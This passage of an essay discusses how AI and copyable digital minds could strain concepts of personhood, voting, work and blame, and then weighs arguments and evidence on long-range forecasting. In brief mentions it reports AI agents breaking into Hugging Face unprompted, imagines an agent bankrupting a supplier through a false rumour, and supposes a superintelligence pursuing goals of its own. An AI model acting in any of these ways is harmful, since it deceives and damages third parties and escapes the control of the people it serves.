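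It is less clear what happens if two emulations of the same person wake up. The philosopher Derek Parfit discussed a similar case, usually called fission, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Surgeons divide your brain and put each half into a new body. Both people who wake up have your memories and character. Parfit assumes that you would survive if just one half were transplanted successfully. This has some support, since people have survived the loss of half their brain.

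It seems that one of three things has happened to you. You could be just one of the two, but nothing distinguishes them, so choosing one would be arbitrary. You could be both, but then they must be the same person as each other, even though they could now play tennis against each other. Or you could have died, but it is odd to call this death when either half alone would have kept you alive. Parfit thought you should care about whether your memories, intentions and character continue, and that they can continue even if nobody afterwards is strictly you.

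Not everyone accepts this. David Lewis argued that two people had shared the body from the start and later separated. Others think a person is a living organism, and an organism doesn't move to a new body when half its brain does. Philosophers can leave the question open because no surgeon performs the operation, but judges would have to answer it if people began to copy themselves. Suppose a woman with a house, a mortgage and a husband makes a copy of herself. Both women remember buying the house and getting married. A court could divide the property, give it all to whichever of them still runs on the original hardware, or treat the pair as something like a company.

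Merging would cause different problems. If one copy commits fraud during a year apart and the two then combine their memories, the resulting mind remembers both committing the crime and knowing nothing about it. With pausing, someone could be alive for years without experiencing them. A woman switched off for 50 years hasn't clearly died, but her husband may want to remarry. A prisoner paused for a 20-year sentence would feel no punishment beyond finding his friends 20 years older.

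Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, acknowledge that an exact copy of a digital mind might be a new person or another instance of the original. They also expect there to be commercial pressure to delete outdated minds and run newer ones on the same hardware. Whether that is mass killing or a software update depends on what counts as a person and what it takes for that person to survive.

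Companies are already legal persons, and in 2017 New Zealand gave the same status to the Whanganui River. An AI system could therefore gain the right to own property or go to court without anyone deciding whether it is conscious.

### One copier against a million voters

The rule of one person, one vote works partly because voters take a long time to produce. A party could encourage its supporters to have children, but it would have to wait 18 years, and the children might vote for another party.

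Copying would remove both obstacles, and if each copy had a vote, elections would go to whoever could afford the most hardware. Suppose a million people oppose a proposal and one newcomer supports it. If she makes 1,000,001 copies of herself, the proposal passes by one vote, even if she doesn't vote herself. In Hanson's imagined economy, where a copy might cost $1 an hour to run, she could run them for an hour on polling day for about $1 million.

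Nobody counts today's AI systems as voters, so mass-produced minds could swing a vote only if some digital minds gained a recognised claim to vote. Bostrom and Shulman think that once people can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, societies will have to change one person, one vote or regulate the creation of minds. In an earlier paper, they suggest asking what we would accept if humans could multiply as easily. If people could make a baby every few minutes out of garden waste, governments would probably restrict reproduction. If people could duplicate themselves, a constitution might make them share their vote with their duplicates. Under that rule, if a million voters opposed a proposal and a newcomer copied herself to pass it, she and her copies would have one vote between them, and the proposal would lose by a million to one.

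Having copies share a vote seems fair on the day they are made, but less so 20 years later, when they have different jobs, friends and opinions. Elections have at least two purposes. They give everyone affected a say, and they combine many people's independent judgements. A million new copies are a million affected beings but provide hardly more than one independent judgement. Among humans, both purposes support roughly the same voting rule. With copies they conflict, and the rule that replaces it will depend partly on which purpose people care about more.

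A society could also deny copies the vote. This is hard to reconcile with two principles that Bostrom and Shulman put forward. Under these principles, two beings that work in the same way and have the same experiences have the same moral status, whatever they are made of and however they came into existence. But Bostrom and Shulman add that equal status doesn't always require equal treatment. They think a society might justifiably limit the political power of illegally made copies, because this would remove a reason for making them. But the copies could fairly complain that they were being penalized for someone else's crime.

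Forecasters can therefore be fairly confident that no society can for long let anyone make copies, give every copy an equal vote and still have elections that money can't simply buy.

A similar conflict arises over universal basic income. A state that pays each of its million citizens $10,000 a year spends $10 billion a year. If 999 million digital citizens join them, the same budget pays each citizen $10 a year, which might be enough to run a cheap digital mind but wouldn't feed a human.

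*Comment on "Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society"*, an online reply to Bostrom and Shulman, argues that their list is too conservative and too anthropomorphic. It compares the list to an attempt to update the Universal Declaration of Human Rights without noticing that the Declaration's basic categories may not survive. Vote-sharing illustrates the problem. If each original shares a single vote with its copies, officials have to count the originals. But if a thousand instances of an AI constantly exchange memories, and some merge every night, there may be no correct number of originals.

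### Work that no longer pays

For most adults in rich countries, a job provides an income, a way to contribute and some standing among other people. These have never gone together perfectly. Parents contribute without pay, and heirs have an income without contributing. An eighteenth-century gentleman had high standing partly because he didn't need a job. But if machines do most jobs for less than people can live on, the three could stop going together for nearly everyone.

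Someone in 2150 who says "I work at the hospital" might spend four days a week talking to patients without pay and live on a share of the profits from automated companies. Tax officials might not call this work, while her friends might think it obviously is. People could stretch the word to cover any serious contribution, or replace it with two narrower words. If people again gained status by not needing to do anything useful, they might stop using "work" as a compliment.

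In an August 2026 preprint, Ruan tries to revise a related concept, economic value, before AI puts pressure on it. Ruan argues that AGI could separate four pairs of things that economists often treat together. Goods could become plentiful with little human labour. Prices could become a worse guide to social benefit, since a life-saving discovery might cost almost nothing to copy. Satisfying people's preferences might not make them better off if AI had shaped those preferences. And an economy could produce more while people's health, relationships and control over their own lives got worse.

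Ruan defines the value of a product or policy as the difference it makes to people's lasting ability to flourish, compared with what would have happened otherwise. The definition takes into account who benefits and what the planet can support. Price and profit are useful but partial evidence of this value. An AI companion that earns a fortune because it is designed to be painful to give up would have a high market value but perhaps a negative value on this definition. More convenience couldn't make up for pushing some people below a basic level of health or autonomy.

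Ruan argues that, besides pay, jobs give people a routine, an identity, skills, company and bargaining power. A society that loses paid jobs has to work out what else will provide each of these, which employment figures can't show.

Ruan's proposal is a useful list of what an economy without jobs might lack, but she deliberately offers no formula and wants legitimate public procedures to settle the weights and minimum levels. Two governments could therefore accept her definition and still disagree about almost every policy. The theory also counts only human and planetary flourishing for now, and Ruan says good evidence of sentient AI would require her to revise this. So even a concept designed for life after AGI depends on how people decide who counts. Better concepts also don't always replace older ones, as governments still rely on GDP even though economists have known its faults for decades.

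### Acts that nobody chose

When people suffer serious harm, they usually look for someone who chose it or carelessly let it happen. That person can then explain, apologise, pay compensation and face punishment. AI that acts with little supervision may cause harm that no human chose. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, but nobody at OpenAI seems to have chosen the attack.

Suppose a company tells an AI agent to cut costs, and the agent bankrupts a supplier by spreading a false rumour. The developer had tested the agent properly, the company had followed the instructions for using it, and the manager had approved only a budget. If none of them could reasonably have expected this, it is hard to find anyone who deserves the blame. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap.

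Lawmakers can close part of the gap by separating compensation from blame. Employers already have to pay for many harms their employees cause, even when the employers did nothing wrong, and a similar rule could make the company pay the supplier. This would probably work well for compensation, but it wouldn't give the supplier anyone to be angry with. People might respond by blaming the AI, blaming executives more harshly than they deserve, or gradually coming to see such harms as nobody's fault.

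Bostrom and Shulman suggest that related instances of an AI, such as copies, might share responsibility for one another's actions. They note that we hold people responsible for what they did when they were younger, and that two instances of an AI may be more alike than one person at 20 and at 60. The analogy is incomplete, because a 20-year-old can affect what she will be like at 60, while one copy may have had no way to influence what another did after they separated.

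Punishment could also stop working as a deterrent. If someone creates a group of minds willing to sacrifice themselves for a goal, threatening its members will achieve little. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that penalties might have to target the group's goal or whoever made the minds.

AI could even challenge the idea that people answer for their actions but not their thoughts. An AI might infer someone's inner life from their public behaviour so accurately that the inference itself violated their privacy. It might also imagine a suffering person in such detail that the imagined person really suffered. Laws against either would have to regulate private thought, which liberal societies have long tried to leave alone.

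### How ventilators changed death

All four cases are still speculative, so it helps to test the mechanism on one that has largely happened already. For most of history, a person's breathing, heartbeat and brain function stopped within minutes of one another. In the 1950s, hospitals began to use ventilators that could keep patients breathing after their brains had stopped working. *Disruptive technologies, engineered concepts, and normative guidance* (Halsband, 2025) explains the resulting confusion. These patients were dead judging by their brain activity and inability to breathe unaided, but alive judging by their heartbeat, so doctors and relatives didn't know whether switching off the ventilator would count as killing.

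In 1968 a committee at Harvard Medical School proposed treating permanent loss of brain function as death. Kansas wrote brain death into law in 1970. Under a 1981 model law, which most American states adopted, a person is dead if their circulation and breathing have irreversibly stopped, or if their entire brain has irreversibly stopped working.

Japanese hospitals had the same machines, but many people in Japan were suspicious of brain death. In August 1968 the surgeon Juro Wada performed the country's first heart transplant. The patient died within three months, and prosecutors investigated whether the donor had really been dead. They brought no charges, but the suspicion remained, and parliament passed a transplant law only in 1997. Under that law, doctors could treat a brain-dead patient as dead only if the patient had agreed in writing to both the diagnosis and the donation, and the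 family didn't object. One patient could therefore be legally dead while another in the same condition was legally alive, because only the first had signed a form. Since 2010 a family has been able to consent if the patient left no instructions.

A careful forecaster in 1959 could have predicted the conflict. That year two French neurologists described patients in this state, whom they called "beyond coma". If a person is alive as long as the heart beats, surgeons who remove a beating heart for transplant kill the donor. So a society had to change its criterion of death, forgo such transplants or let doctors kill donors. The United States changed its criterion, while surgeons in Japan performed no heart transplants between 1968 and 1999.

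The forecaster would have found it much harder to predict what each country would do. Some writers explain Japan's choice by its traditions about the body and the family, which the forecaster might have considered. But the Wada case clearly mattered too, and nobody in 1959 could have known about it. The forecaster would also have needed to foresee heart transplants, which began in 1967 and made the question much more urgent.

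Americans haven't entirely settled when a person is dead either. In 2013 doctors in California declared a 13-year-old girl, Jahi McMath, brain-dead. Her family moved her to New Jersey, where the law lets people reject brain death on religious grounds. New Jersey issued a second death certificate for her in 2018.

Löhr (2023), in *Do socially disruptive technologies really change our concepts or just our conceptions?*, asks whether technologies change concepts such as death or only how we apply them. He recommends looking at how a whole network of concepts changes. Most of the network around death has survived. The dead still leave property to their heirs, and their widows can still remarry. It is therefore much safer to forecast that people in 2150 will distinguish the living from the dead than to forecast that they will use today's test for death.

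### Concepts also steer technology

Concepts also influence technology. *Conceptual Mediation in Technomoral Change* argues that they help determine a technology's moral effects, and uses brain death as an example. The new concept gave American surgeons a supply of organs. Japanese surgeons, who lacked that supply, became leaders in transplanting part of a healthy relative's liver. The two countries had similar machines but developed different kinds of medicine, partly because they defined death differently.

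A country's concept of killing could affect which digital minds are built there. If a country treated deleting a digital mind as killing, its companies would have a strong reason to avoid designs that might be conscious, while companies in a country that treated deletion as ordinary maintenance would have less reason to avoid them. Each country would then end up with the kind of AI that suited its concept, and its citizens might find their own view more and more obvious.

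This makes it harder to judge a technology in advance. Swierstra (2013), in *Nanotechnology and Technomoral Change*, points out that new technologies can unsettle the norms we use to judge them. People who grow up among copies may find our worries about copying quaint, and we can't tell whether they will understand the matter better or worse than we do.

People can try to choose their concepts deliberately, which philosophers call conceptual engineering. According to Ibo van de Poel (2025), this can mean improving a concept, creating a new one, discarding an old one or repairing one that technology has disrupted. But somebody has to persuade everyone else to adopt the change. Astronomers could vote on "planet" because most people let them decide what it means. No group has that authority over "person", and the companies that make digital minds would have a financial interest in how it is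 defined.

### What a conceptual forecast can say

A forecaster can list the features a concept ties together and ask which of them AI could separate. They can then find the laws and customs that rely on those features staying together, and identify which combinations would stop working. A forecaster can find the conflict over copied voters this way, although no society has faced it.

The method is much less useful for predicting which arrangement will replace the present one. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance that by 2150 some copyable minds will have a recognised claim to vote, and a 95% chance that, if they do, society will have restricted copying, changed equal voting or let money decide elections. The chance that at least one of these changes comes about in this way is then 57%. If the three are equally likely and only one happens, each has a 19% chance. These numbers are invented,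 but a forecaster can often expect that the present arrangement will probably end and still consider each particular replacement unlikely.

History might help to narrow the list. *Pistols, pills, pork and ploughs* (Steinert et al.) examines four moral revolutions in which technology played a part, and finds many mechanisms but also some general patterns. Four cases can suggest what to look for, but they are too few to give reliable probabilities.

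The list of replacements may also be incomplete, and some philosophers think new ideas are unpredictable in principle. A forecaster in 1959 might well have listed the heart and the brain as rival tests of death, but would have needed unusual imagination to add a rule under which a patient's signature helped determine whether the patient was dead.

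## The argument that new ideas cannot be predicted

A forecaster in 1959 who failed to foresee Japan's rule about signatures may just have lacked imagination. The philosopher Karl Popper thought there was also a logical obstacle. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) he attacked historicism, the belief that social scientists should aim to predict the course of history and can do so by finding the laws or trends behind it. His main target was Marxism, which he had accepted for a time when he was young. Vaden Masrani quotes the argument in *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives*, an essay against longtermism. Its core has three steps:

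1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict the future growth of scientific knowledge.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.

Step 1 is hard to deny. Popper noted that even people who think ideas are only by-products of material conditions can accept it. He considered step 2 decisive, because anyone who could say today what scientists will discover tomorrow would already have discovered it. He gave a fuller proof elsewhere, using a technique he credited to Alan Turing. Its central idea is that a predictor can't work out its own future results in advance. A computer that tried to calculate today what it will conclude next week would have to do next week's reasoning. If it finished early, the conclusion would no longer be a future one. Popper thought the same was true of a whole society of scientists.

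Step 3 doesn't quite follow, since new knowledge can strongly influence history without influencing all of it. Popper recognised this, and wrote that he had ruled out predicting historical developments only to the extent that new knowledge may affect them. He also accepted conditional predictions about what will happen if certain conditions hold. An economist can predict that capping rents far below the market price will cause a shortage of flats, without knowing whether any government will do it.

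### Inventing the wheel by predicting it

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre argued for a stronger conclusion in *Predictability and Explanation in the Social Sciences* (1972): attempts to explain society scientifically are bound to fail, because scientific explanation requires a kind of predictability that social events don't have. *After Virtue* (1981) describes four sources of this unpredictability, beginning with new ideas.

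He illustrates this with an example from Popper. Someone in the Stone Age predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. A friend asks what a wheel is. To answer, the forecaster has to describe a rim, a hub and spokes, and in doing so invents the wheel. The prediction can't come before the invention, because explaining the prediction is enough to make the invention.

MacIntyre applies this argument only to radically new concepts. People could predict flying machines long before they could build one, because they already knew about birds and machines and only had to combine the two ideas. He also applies the argument outside science, to Greek tragedy and Martin Luther's doctrine of salvation by faith alone. Nobody could have predicted either, although historians may be able to explain both afterwards. Luther's doctrine helped divide Europe's churches and states, so an unpredictable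 idea can change institutions.

MacIntyre also argues from mathematics. In 1936 the logician Alonzo Church proved that no mechanical procedure can decide, for every statement of arithmetic, whether it has a proof. MacIntyre infers that no computer program could predict which theorems mathematicians will prove in the next ten years. This doesn't follow, because Church's result only rules out a procedure that is right about every statement. A program that was right about 80% of famous open problems would be an excellent forecaster, and Church's result doesn't exclude it.

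The wheel example is more convincing, but it shows only that nobody can predict an invention in terms that reveal how it works. The Stone Age forecaster could still have predicted that somebody would find an easier way to move heavy loads. MacIntyre makes the same distinction when he discusses a chess player with an identical twin. If the twins always make the same moves, and one learns that the other faced his current position yesterday, he can predict that he will make the move his brother made, but not whether he will move the knight or the bishop.

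Engineers have made useful forecasts that a problem would be solved before anyone knew how. For years the semiconductor industry published a roadmap of how small the parts of a chip would need to become, and marked targets in red when nobody yet knew how to manufacture parts that small. Engineers later worked out how to meet many of these targets. They could reasonably expect to find solutions because they had solved similar problems for decades. A forecaster has much less reason to expect that people will find, say, a fair way to give copied minds the vote.

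### Decisions, games and accidents

MacIntyre's other three sources of unpredictability don't require any new ideas. One is that people can't predict their own actions when these depend on decisions they haven't yet made. An outside observer faces the same limit, because the observer also has undecided choices, and some of these will affect the people being observed.

Another is that social life resembles a game in which players try to predict one another while hiding their own plans. Unlike chess players, they often play several games at once. In a wage negotiation, a union leader may want a job with the employer after retirement, while the government's mediator may be planning to run for office in a district full of union members. It may not even be clear who is playing. A moderately good player of a board game about the Battle of Gettysburg can win as the Confederates, although General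 Lee lost, because the player knows which units will arrive and where the battlefield ends, while Lee didn't know that he was about to fight that battle.

The last source of unpredictability is pure accident, because no one can allow for every small event that might matter. William III of England died after his horse stumbled on a molehill, and Napoleon had a cold at Waterloo.

Many small accidents and decisions can still produce a predictable total. If each of a million drivers has an independent 5% chance of crashing this year, an insurer can expect 50,000 crashes, and the actual number will usually be within 1% of that. MacIntyre accepts that such statistical regularities exist, along with daily routines, natural laws and some social causes. But founding an institution isn't an average of a million independent events. If a few people could lock in a constitution, their moods and mistakes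 might matter for thousands of years.

He also argued that computers that learn, compete and make decisions would be just as unable as people to predict radically new ideas, their own undecided choices or one another's strategies. So even if AI becomes far better than people at forecasting, it may not be able to predict a society in which it takes part.

### Minds greater than our own

Popper's and MacIntyre's arguments apply to any century in which people have new ideas. Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science-fiction writer, gave a reason to think AI will make the future much harder to predict. Fisher and Severini recount that in 1983 he published the first claim that a technological singularity was inevitable. He held that once minds greater than our own exist, humans will no longer be able to understand the world. To foresee what such minds will think of, we would have to be able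 to think of it ourselves.

If Vinge is right, AI progress makes the future harder to predict rather than narrowing the possibilities. Stronger evidence of rapid progress would then leave a forecaster less certain about parliaments, as in the earlier example, and about nearly every other institution.

AI could have a milder version of this effect without being more intelligent than people. If it only made new ideas arrive ten times as fast, people would have as many by 2150 as they would otherwise have by about 3270.

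But Vinge also made forecasts that don't fit well with his pessimism. In 1983 he said nobody could yet predict how the singularity would come about, but he was surer that it would come. In a 1993 paper for NASA he argued that people would do whatever it took to build superintelligent machines first, because the winner would gain so much. He was predicting the result of a competition from the competitors' incentives, without knowing what they would invent.

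Chess shows that it is possible to predict the result of a game against a more intelligent player without being able to predict that player's moves. A novice who could predict every move of a strong chess program could play as well as the program by making those moves. The novice cannot do this, but can still be almost certain of losing. Under the Elo rating system, a player rated d points above an opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)), counting a draw as half a point. Against a program rated 3,500, a novice rated 1,000 would score about half a point in a million games, if the formula holds for such large gaps.

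This works because the novice knows the program's goal and knows that it faces no serious opposition. If two equally strong programs play, an onlooker knows the goal of each but not which will win. Nobody yet knows what goals a superintelligent AI would have. MacIntyre makes a similar point about real life, where a knight move may be answered with a lob across the net because the players may not be playing the same game.

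How far Vinge is right therefore depends partly on whether AI reliably follows instructions. If a superintelligent AI obeyed people who had stated their goals and had no strong rivals, a forecaster could expect those people to get roughly what they wanted, without knowing how they would do it. If the AI instead had goals of its own that nobody understood, a forecaster could expect only that it would probably achieve them, whatever they were.

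### Limits and incentives that new ideas don't remove

Some limits hold no matter how clever the inventor is. By the 1850s physicists knew that an engine working between a hot absolute temperature T₁ and a cold one T₂ can turn at most 1 − T₂/T₁ of its heat into work. Between 900 and 300 kelvin (about 627°C and 27°C), the limit is two-thirds. Someone who understood this could have predicted that no engine running between those temperatures would do better in 2150, even though nobody had yet invented the diesel engine or the gas turbine.

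This kind of forecast is very reliable but often rules out little. The speed of light prevents anyone from governing a distant star system by daily telephone call, but we can't infer from it whether the people there will hold elections.

Forecasts based on incentives rule out more possibilities but are less certain. If machines could do a job cheaply, employers would have little reason to pay people more than the machines cost, and a forecaster can predict this without knowing how the machines work. However, a new idea could change the incentive, for instance by giving employers an unforeseen way to profit from hiring people. These forecasts are safest when they concern something that many different inventions would make cheaper.

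### Is society unpredictable in principle?

MacIntyre's argument met objections at once. Morrison (1972), in *Do Social Events Defy Scientific Prediction?*, rejected it because it would rule out scientific explanation or prediction of anything social, and therefore social science itself. Her objection seems fair to MacIntyre's 1972 paper, but *After Virtue* leaves room for a modest social science. MacIntyre argues that even its best generalisations will hold only "characteristically and for the most part", and that a few counterexamples don't refute them.

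In *A Response to MacIntyre* (1972), the philosopher Charles Taylor agreed with much of MacIntyre's paper but thought it didn't need to rely on unpredictability. He argued that many events are unpredictable because how people interpret themselves helps make those events what they are. For example, whether handing over money is a gift, a loan or a bribe depends partly on what the people involved think they are doing. If Taylor is right, a forecaster could predict exactly how people in 2150 will spend their days and still not know whether they will be "working".

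Social prediction may be difficult even without new ideas. Little (1993), in *On the scope and limits of generalizations in the social sciences*, argues that social phenomena don't fall into natural kinds. All samples of water behave alike because they have the same structure, but two parliaments may have almost nothing in common except the name. He therefore considers social predictions generally unreliable. But he thinks social causes work through the constraints and opportunities that institutions create for individuals, so a forecaster may do better by studying the incentives inside a particular parliament than by looking for a pattern that holds for all parliaments.

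Something can be hard to predict without being impossible to predict, though. Lohse (2024), in *Social Emergence and Unpredictability*, examines three arguments that some social events are unpredictable in principle, and rejects them all. The sociologist Niklas Luhmann argued that outsiders can't know enough about an organisation's internal structures, which its whole history has shaped, to predict how it will respond to something like a tax reform. Lohse replies that researchers can interview staff, read internal documents and compare similar organisations. This lets them say roughly which outcomes are likely, though not exactly what an organisation will do.

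Another argument is based on chaos. In a chaotic system, tiny differences in starting conditions grow so fast that the system's later path becomes unpredictable. If an error doubled every year, it would grow by a factor of about 2 × 10³⁷ between now and 2150, so no measurement could be accurate enough. The usual social example is the fall of the Berlin Wall on 9 November 1989, when an East German spokesman improvised an answer at a press conference and crowds forced the border open that night.

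Lohse accepts that real chaos would be a permanent barrier to prediction for beings with limited knowledge. But he argues that a dramatic story isn't enough to show that a society is chaotic. That would take a mathematical model that fits the society and is sensitive to small differences in starting conditions, and there are no uncontroversial examples. Researchers disagree even about stock markets, which have unusually good data. For East Germany, it isn't clear what to measure, or whether the system should include West Germany or the whole Cold War. So societies may or may not be chaotic in the strict sense.

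Even if new ideas arise from a chaotic process, chaos doesn't make everything unpredictable. Weather is chaotic, and nobody can forecast the exact temperature in Berlin at noon on 9 November 2050, but it will almost certainly be between −15°C and 25°C.

The third argument comes from the philosopher C. D. Broad. In 1925 he pointed out that chemists couldn't deduce a new compound's properties from everything they knew about its elements, and suggested that this might be impossible even in theory. Within two years, quantum mechanics began to explain chemical bonds. Lohse concedes that societies might have properties that can't be deduced from the behaviour of individuals, but says we know far too little about that behaviour to make a good case for it. Broad's mistake also shows that something may turn out to be predictable even if no current theory predicts it.

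Lohse makes a good case that these arguments fail, but none of them is Popper's. He also defends simulation as a real form of prediction, but new ideas pose a special problem for simulation. A computer can predict how a city will divide into separate neighbourhoods by simulating where each resident moves. If it simulated scientists well enough to predict their next big idea, the simulated scientists would have the idea first, and the programmers could read it in the output.

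### Popper against longtermism

Masrani uses Popper to argue that longtermism depends on predictions nobody can make. He distinguishes laws from trends. Astronomers can predict that Halley's Comet will return in 2061 because the law of gravity will still hold. The growth of computing power is only a trend, and trends stop. A child who grows a foot in one year and two feet in the next won't be fifty feet tall at fifty. He thinks people who make forecasts about AI mistake trends for laws.

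Max Daniel, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, answered an earlier version of this argument. He said that climate science shows some long-run prediction is possible, and that AI forecasts differ from climate forecasts only in degree. He said longtermists can also make conditional predictions, such as how much computing people could buy in a given year if present trends continued. And if Popper's sense of "impossible to predict" were the one that mattered for decisions, he argued, nobody could plan for economic or technological change.

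Masrani replies that climate forecasts rest on physical laws, which is only partly true. Scientists can use physics to estimate how much the Earth will warm if carbon dioxide doubles, but whether it doubles depends on what people burn, which depends on inventions such as cheaper solar panels. Climate forecasts for 2100 therefore combine physical laws with guesses about new knowledge, and Daniel is right that these forecasts are still useful.

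However, a conditional forecast is only as reliable as the link between its condition and its result, and AI forecasters have no equivalent of the greenhouse effect. Nobody knows of a law that could be used to predict what would happen to parliaments if machines did all the work, and experts already disagree about how AI would affect wages. Forecasts of how AI will affect the institutions of 2150 rely mostly on economic reasoning that nobody has been able to test under similar conditions.

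Masrani also goes too far in the other direction. He gives "we will have AGI in the next 50 years" as an example of a completely nonsensical prediction. He wrote this when GPT-3 was current, and AI has since improved so much that many forecasters now expect AGI well within 50 years. They may be wrong, but the prediction isn't nonsense. Masrani accepts that people can extrapolate trends a limited distance into the future.

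Masrani also objects to the very large numbers longtermists use. They may multiply 10,000 centuries by ten billion lives a century to get 100 trillion future lives, which he considers another careless extrapolation. Longtermists can reasonably answer that this is the size of one possible future, not a prediction that it will happen. But the number doesn't show whether an action today would make that future more likely, and new ideas could easily make any estimate of that effect wrong.

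### Which long-run forecasts survive

The argument from new ideas is strongest against anyone who claims to have found the path history must take. Fisher and Severini report that the systems theorist Graeme Snooks accuses Kurzweil and other believers in the singularity of historicism. The charge fits Kurzweil, who calls the singularity our destiny, but it applies much less to someone who gives AGI a 50% chance by 2050 and would change that number if progress slowed.

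The argument also rules out any forecast that has to describe a radically new concept, and any claim to have listed every possible institution. A forecaster can allow for this by reserving some probability for arrangements nobody has described. For the government of a particular country in 2150, that might mean 60% for democracy, 30% for some familiar kind of authoritarian rule and 10% for something new. If AI is likely to speed up the flow of ideas, the forecaster might raise the probability of something new to 30%, which lowers the other two to about 47% and 23%. Nobody knows how large this reserve should be, although the record of past forecasts might give some idea.

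Forecasts about new combinations of existing ideas are much safer than forecasts about new ideas. A voter who can copy herself is such a combination, like a flying machine. People understand both voting and copying, so philosophers can already foresee the conflict over copied voters. They can't predict a solution that uses a concept nobody has yet.

Popper's argument also depends on knowledge continuing to grow and to affect institutions. If a world government stopped research, or if its AI guardians kept new ideas from changing the constitution, that constitution would become much easier to forecast. But a forecaster today would still have to predict what the founders will write, which may depend on ideas that nobody has had yet.

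## How well long-range forecasts have done

A forecaster who assigns a 10% probability to arrangements nobody has described is guessing at that number. Past forecasts could help to set it, but there are only a few collections of clear predictions that were made long ago and later checked. Nearly all of these collections cover forecasts of less than 40 years ahead, and researchers disagree about how good the forecasts were.

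### Did expert accuracy fall to chance?

The best-known evidence comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who began collecting forecasts from 284 experts on politics and economics in the 1980s. Each expert gave probabilities for about four countries, two inside their own field and two outside it. A typical question had three possible outcomes, such as a country's defence spending rising, falling or staying about the same, so random guesses would be right a third of the time.

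In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner wrote that the experts' accuracy "declined toward chance five years out". They saw no evidence that anyone could predict politics or economics ten years ahead, apart from the very obvious and the occasional lucky hit.

In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, a review for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2019) re-examined Tetlock's figures and found a smaller decline than he had expected. By one of Tetlock's measures, which shows how well forecasts separate events that happen from those that don't, the experts captured about 16% of the variation in outcomes over one or two years and about 13% over longer periods, mostly three to five years. Their ability to tell outcomes apart therefore fell by about a fifth but stayed well above chance. Tarsney also thinks Tetlock may have interpreted his own data too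 pessimistically.

Chance is an easy standard to beat, though, and Tetlock's experts had trouble beating a simple rule that assumes things will keep happening as often as they have in the past. The data also provided little evidence about forecasts of ten years or more, because only a few had come due when he published his results in 2005. Tetlock now takes a more moderate view. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) states that the earlier study never showed that forecasting beyond three or five years was futile.

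### Forecasts over 25 years

The 2023 study checked a small set of longer forecasts whose end dates had passed. In 1988, 13 people had estimated how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, 34 people answered similar questions and also made forecasts about 40 possible border changes and secessions.

A follow-up by the same researchers, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2024), reports how well the forecasters ranked the cases. The score is the chance that a forecaster gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen country that went nuclear than to a randomly chosen country that didn't. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect ranking scores 1.

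| Topic and forecasters | 5 years ahead | 25 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, specialists | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Nuclear weapons, other forecasters | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Borders, specialists and others alike | 0.86 | 0.75 |

The specialists did impressively well for people who spent about a minute on each country. They gave India, Pakistan and North Korea, the three countries that did declare themselves nuclear powers, average chances of 71% to 75% over 25 years, while other forecasters gave them 51% to 54%. When specialists put the chance of a country going nuclear above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the others.

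Specialists were no better than non-specialists at forecasting border changes. Tetlock and colleagues discuss an explanation from the political scientist Daniel Treisman, who thinks expertise helps most when causes are regular but not obvious. A country needs only a few things to build a nuclear bomb, including the technology and a government that thinks the benefits outweigh the sanctions. Borders change for many different reasons, and knowing a lot about Quebec may not help much in forecasting what happens in Sudan.

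The results have several limitations, most of which Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge. They chose questions about things that change slowly, to give the forecasters a reasonable chance of success. Only three countries became nuclear powers, so the scores depend on very few events. The specialists gave Iran a 52% chance of becoming one, and it had not declared itself a nuclear power by 2022. If it had, and had set off an arms race in the Middle East, the specialists' advantage might have disappeared.

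Comparing the 25-year study with Tetlock's later Good Judgment Project, which mostly asked about events one to six months away, suggests that the subject of a question can matter more than how far ahead forecasters must look. Muehlhauser reports that ordinary forecasters in the later project did about as well as chance on questions with a little over a year left before they closed. Forecasters in the 25-year study did much better over a far longer period because they were ranking countries by slow-moving risks.

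The border questions are more like a forecast about parliaments or property than the nuclear questions are, because they are about whether particular states will keep their territory. They were also harder, and were the ones where specialist knowledge didn't help.

### Counting old predictions

Instead of waiting 25 years for results, other researchers have gone through old reports and checked which forecasts came true. In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) tested whether nine features of a forecast affected its accuracy, as part of a project covering about 300 technology forecasts. Only the forecasting method and the time horizon made a statistically significant difference. They also concluded that long-term forecasts did worse than random guesses.

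*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018) used a similar method on forecasts of ten years or more. Open Philanthropy chose the source documents, which included *The Limits to Growth* and the first report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Mullins could check 435 forecasts, and counted a forecast as a success if the event happened and its predicted date was off by no more than 30% of the forecast's length. An event predicted for ten years ahead could therefore come up to three years early or late.

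About 35% of the forecasts succeeded. The rate was 34% at ten years, 33% at 11 to 20 years and 36% beyond that. These similar rates are compatible with errors that grow in proportion to time, because the 30% rule allows larger errors for more distant forecasts. A 30-year forecast could miss by nine years and still count as a success.

Mullins, who also co-authored the 2013 study, concluded that every forecasting method beat random guessing, but the statistical test doesn't support this. The test assumed that each method was at least as good as guessing and looked for strong evidence against that. Expert opinion succeeded 17% of the time, below the 21% that Mullins calculated for a random guess, but it passed because the shortfall was too small to count as strong evidence. The overall success rate of 35% is well above 21%, but the 21% depends on assumptions about how someone would guess a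 date. Muehlhauser doesn't find these assumptions convincing in either study.

He had commissioned Mullins's study, and he advises against drawing major conclusions from it. The notes that Open Philanthropy published with his review give an example. A 1978 forecast was that 55.2% of Canadian women of working age would have jobs in 1990. The true figure was 58.5%, so the forecast seems good. But the study treated it as a prediction that the rate would first reach 55.2% in 1990. The rate had reached that level in about 1985, so the study counted the forecast as a failure.

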